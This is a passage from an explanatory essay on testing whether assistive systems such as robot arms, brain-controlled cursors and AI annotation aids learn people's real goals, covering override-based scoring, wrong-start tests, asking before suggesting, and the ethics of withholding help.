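For options on a screen, the equivalent is to randomly vary which ones appear and in what order, and to log the probability of each arrangement. The engineer can then use inverse-propensity weighting to estimate what people would choose under a different policy. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a large experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, who gave more than 100,000 comments on a website a starting vote of +1, a starting vote of −1, or no starting vote. A starting vote of +1 made further positive votes more likely. A starting vote of −1 attracted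 more negative votes but also more positive ones, apparently from people who wanted to counterbalance it. The net effect of the negative vote was not statistically significant, so an average near zero can hide strong reactions in both directions.

Randomly varying the level of help burdens people less than withholding it, because every session still includes some help. But it requires extrapolating to unassisted behaviour. Data from three levels between 0.3 and 0.7 don't show what happens at 0 if people change how they push once they notice that the arm is barely helping.

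### Scoring predictions only on overrides

Some checks need only existing logs. Suppose a log covers 1,000 moments, and the person overrode the system in 40 of them. A goal model that mostly repeats the old system's guesses will match the other 960 automatically, because the actions recorded there were the system's own. If it also predicts 10 of the 40 overrides correctly, its overall accuracy is 97 per cent. Its accuracy on the overrides alone is more informative, at 25 per cent.

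That figure is also biased. Every override is a disagreement with the old system, so a new model that contradicted the old one everywhere would tend to do well. The engineer should therefore add a random sample of silent moments that the person has reviewed.

Overrides also leave out the errors that people fail to notice. If a system made 100 errors of each of the two types that Beck and colleagues measured, reviewers would correct 82 of the misspelt numbers and 31 of the misapplied rules. Misspelt numbers would then make up nearly three quarters of the test. Planted errors, described in the section on corrections, show how often a person catches each type. Dividing the number of corrections of each type by that rate restores the balance, unless the person never catches that type.

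### Restarting from a wrong goal

If the person's behaviour determines what the system learns, the goals it starts with shouldn't matter much. The engineer can test this by giving the goal model deliberately wrong starting goals and retraining as usual.

In the kitchen example, half of a group of similar users could get a robot that starts at 0 and the other half one that starts at 40. If their goals stay at 20 and they keep pushing, both halves end at 20. If their goals drift as in the previous section's illustration, with β at 0.9, one half ends at 10.5 and the other at 29.5. The starting points were 40 centimetres apart and the end points are 19 apart, so almost half of the difference in the robot's first guess has become a difference in what people want, which none of the other tests detects.

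The runs have to be long enough that slow learning isn't mistaken for influence. With fixed goals and β at 0.9, the two halves would still be at 8.2 and 31.8 cm after five sessions. At β = 0.5 they would be within a centimetre of 20 by then. But a weaker robot also influences people's goals less, so the test would understate the influence at normal strength.

*Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* reports a test of this type on a brain-controlled cursor. The researchers scrambled a decoder by randomly swapping settings between neurons. On two days, they trained a monkey's decoder once from the scrambled version and once from the normal starting point. After training, the monkey completed about 14.5 trials a minute with either decoder, and the two decoders' settings had moved much closer together. But the software had access to the targets and used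 them to label the data, so this shows recovery from a bad reading of the signals, not from a wrong goal. Gürel and Mehring removed the labels in simulation. Their decoders started with no information about what the neural signals meant and still learned to hit nearly every target, though the simulated user never gave up.

The result was worse when people were choosing what to like. In the experiment reported in *Leading the Herd astray*, 12,207 people listened to and downloaded songs by unknown bands in an online market where the researchers had inverted the songs' popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains that for a market to recover, enough people have to resist the influence and choose what is best, which gives others a reason to do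 the same. When an assistant has only one user, any correction has to come from that user's own resistance.

This test has the most serious drawbacks because it deliberately gives people bad help and changes their goals where those can change. That may be acceptable when the goal concerns the position of a cup, with the users' consent and a correction afterwards. It would be hard to justify for a news feed or an assistant that gives medical advice.

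### Asking before showing anything

The software can also ask people what they want, as long as it asks before showing them a suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators made their own judgement first and saw the language model's answer afterwards, to avoid anchoring.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, checked whether such first answers are unassisted. They had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI, 28 days apart. In the session with the AI, students gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and could then change it. Their first answers were right 60.4 per cent of the time, the same as in the session without AI. After seeing the AI's answer, they changed 184 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 59 right ones to wrong ones. These changes affected about a tenth of the 2,550 diagnoses.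 Committing to an answer first may make people harder to sway, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

Asking people takes a few seconds each time, but they can only report what they know about themselves. METR found developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up quite unreliable. Answering a question like "Where do you want the cup?" is easier than estimating a speed-up, but someone who has got used to 10 centimetres will give that as their answer.

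### When unassisted behaviour is a poor standard

The main objection to these tests is that unassisted behaviour doesn't always show a person's goals either. A paralysed user has none in the strict sense, as the first section explained, and someone whose hand tires quickly may leave the cup at 12 centimetres because they couldn't get it to 20. The monkey in the decoder study had the same problem when it began with a poor decoder and no assistance. On 3 of 8 days it never gained control and stopped playing, and the cursor often got stuck at the edge of the workspace, so nobody could infer from those cursor paths which target the monkey wanted.

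Unassisted judgements can also miss things. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators labelled what a sentence reveals about its speaker. The labels they gave in their routine work were nearly always right, but for most categories they missed about half of the cases. *WhoSaidIt* measured this on examples where people and the model had disagreed, so annotators probably miss a smaller share in ordinary text. Still, a check that treated the unassisted labels as the truth would have penalised the model for finding cases that people had missed.

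Even experts may not settle the matter. The AI in the X-ray study had learned from the labels of a public image collection. Measured against those labels, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain came from the borderline images, where the AI had moved students towards the collection's label. But the three graders often disagreed, and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the graders' labels are closer to the truth than the collection's.

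One reply to the objection is to switch off only the help that depends on the goal model. A robot arm can still filter out a tremor and move at a comfortable speed without heading for any particular object, and a paralysed person can keep using the decoder with the copilot off. The sessions are still assisted, but the assistance no longer favours one goal.

If some goal-directed help has to stay on, the engineer can measure how much of the result comes from that help. In the decoder study, researchers ran the assisted cursor with the monkey's monitor turned off, so the monkey could not take part and the score came from the assistance alone. In the session they plotted, the monkey's assisted score was higher than this, which suggests that the monkey was contributing.

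Tasks with a set target can separate a person's limits from their goals. Suppose a user without goal-directed help moves a cup to 16 centimetres on average when aiming for 20, and to 8 when aiming for 10, falling short by a fifth each time. If they leave the cup at 12 when they choose the position themselves, they were probably aiming for 15. The set targets only show how far the person's movements fall short, and the free choice provides the evidence about their goal. This assumes that people try as hard for their own goals as for the experimenter's.

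Stated goals fill some of the remaining gaps, since a person who can't move a cursor may still be able to answer yes or no. The answers are more convincing when they agree with a different kind of evidence. If the stated goal and the calibrated movement both indicate 15 but the model infers 10, the model is probably wrong. If only the raw unassisted movement disagrees with the model, the cause may be the person's difficulty with the controls.

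### Who goes without help

Withholding help can do harm, so the share of sessions matters ethically as well as statistically. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues put the trade-off in one formula. With N patients, n of them in the holdout set, the total harm is

n k₁ + (N − n) k₂(n)

where k₁ is the average harm to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient whose doctor has a score trained on n people. A larger holdout set leaves more patients without a score but makes the score better for the rest.

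Researchers estimated the best holdout size, meaning how many people should go without a risk score, for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods gave about 10,300 and 13,300, or around 3 per cent, with almost the same total harm. These estimates rest on published figures and synthetic patient data. Under common assumptions the best size grows with the square root of the population, so the share held out shrinks as the population grows. The researchers argue that holding no one out can be less ethical, because everyone then gets a score that becomes less accurate with each update.

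An assistant with one user needs a larger share of unassisted sessions, because it has only a few hundred sessions to draw on instead of thousands. But the person who goes without help also gets the better goal model, whereas in the pregnancy example the benefit goes mostly to other people. Because the user benefits directly, it is easier to ask for consent honestly, provided the user knows the share in advance and can turn the help back on at any time. The engineer should still count sessions where the user does so as unassisted, as originally drawn, because dropping them would leave only the easy sessions.

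The argument fails where even one session without help is unacceptable, because k₁ in the formula is then infinite. The random draw shouldn't include sessions in which an arm carries boiling water or a speech decoder is used for an emergency call. The user and the engineer should agree on these exemptions beforehand, since deciding case by case would bring back the selection problem that METR encountered. The goal model then goes unchecked in those situations, unless the user is willing to rehearse them with cold water or a practice call.
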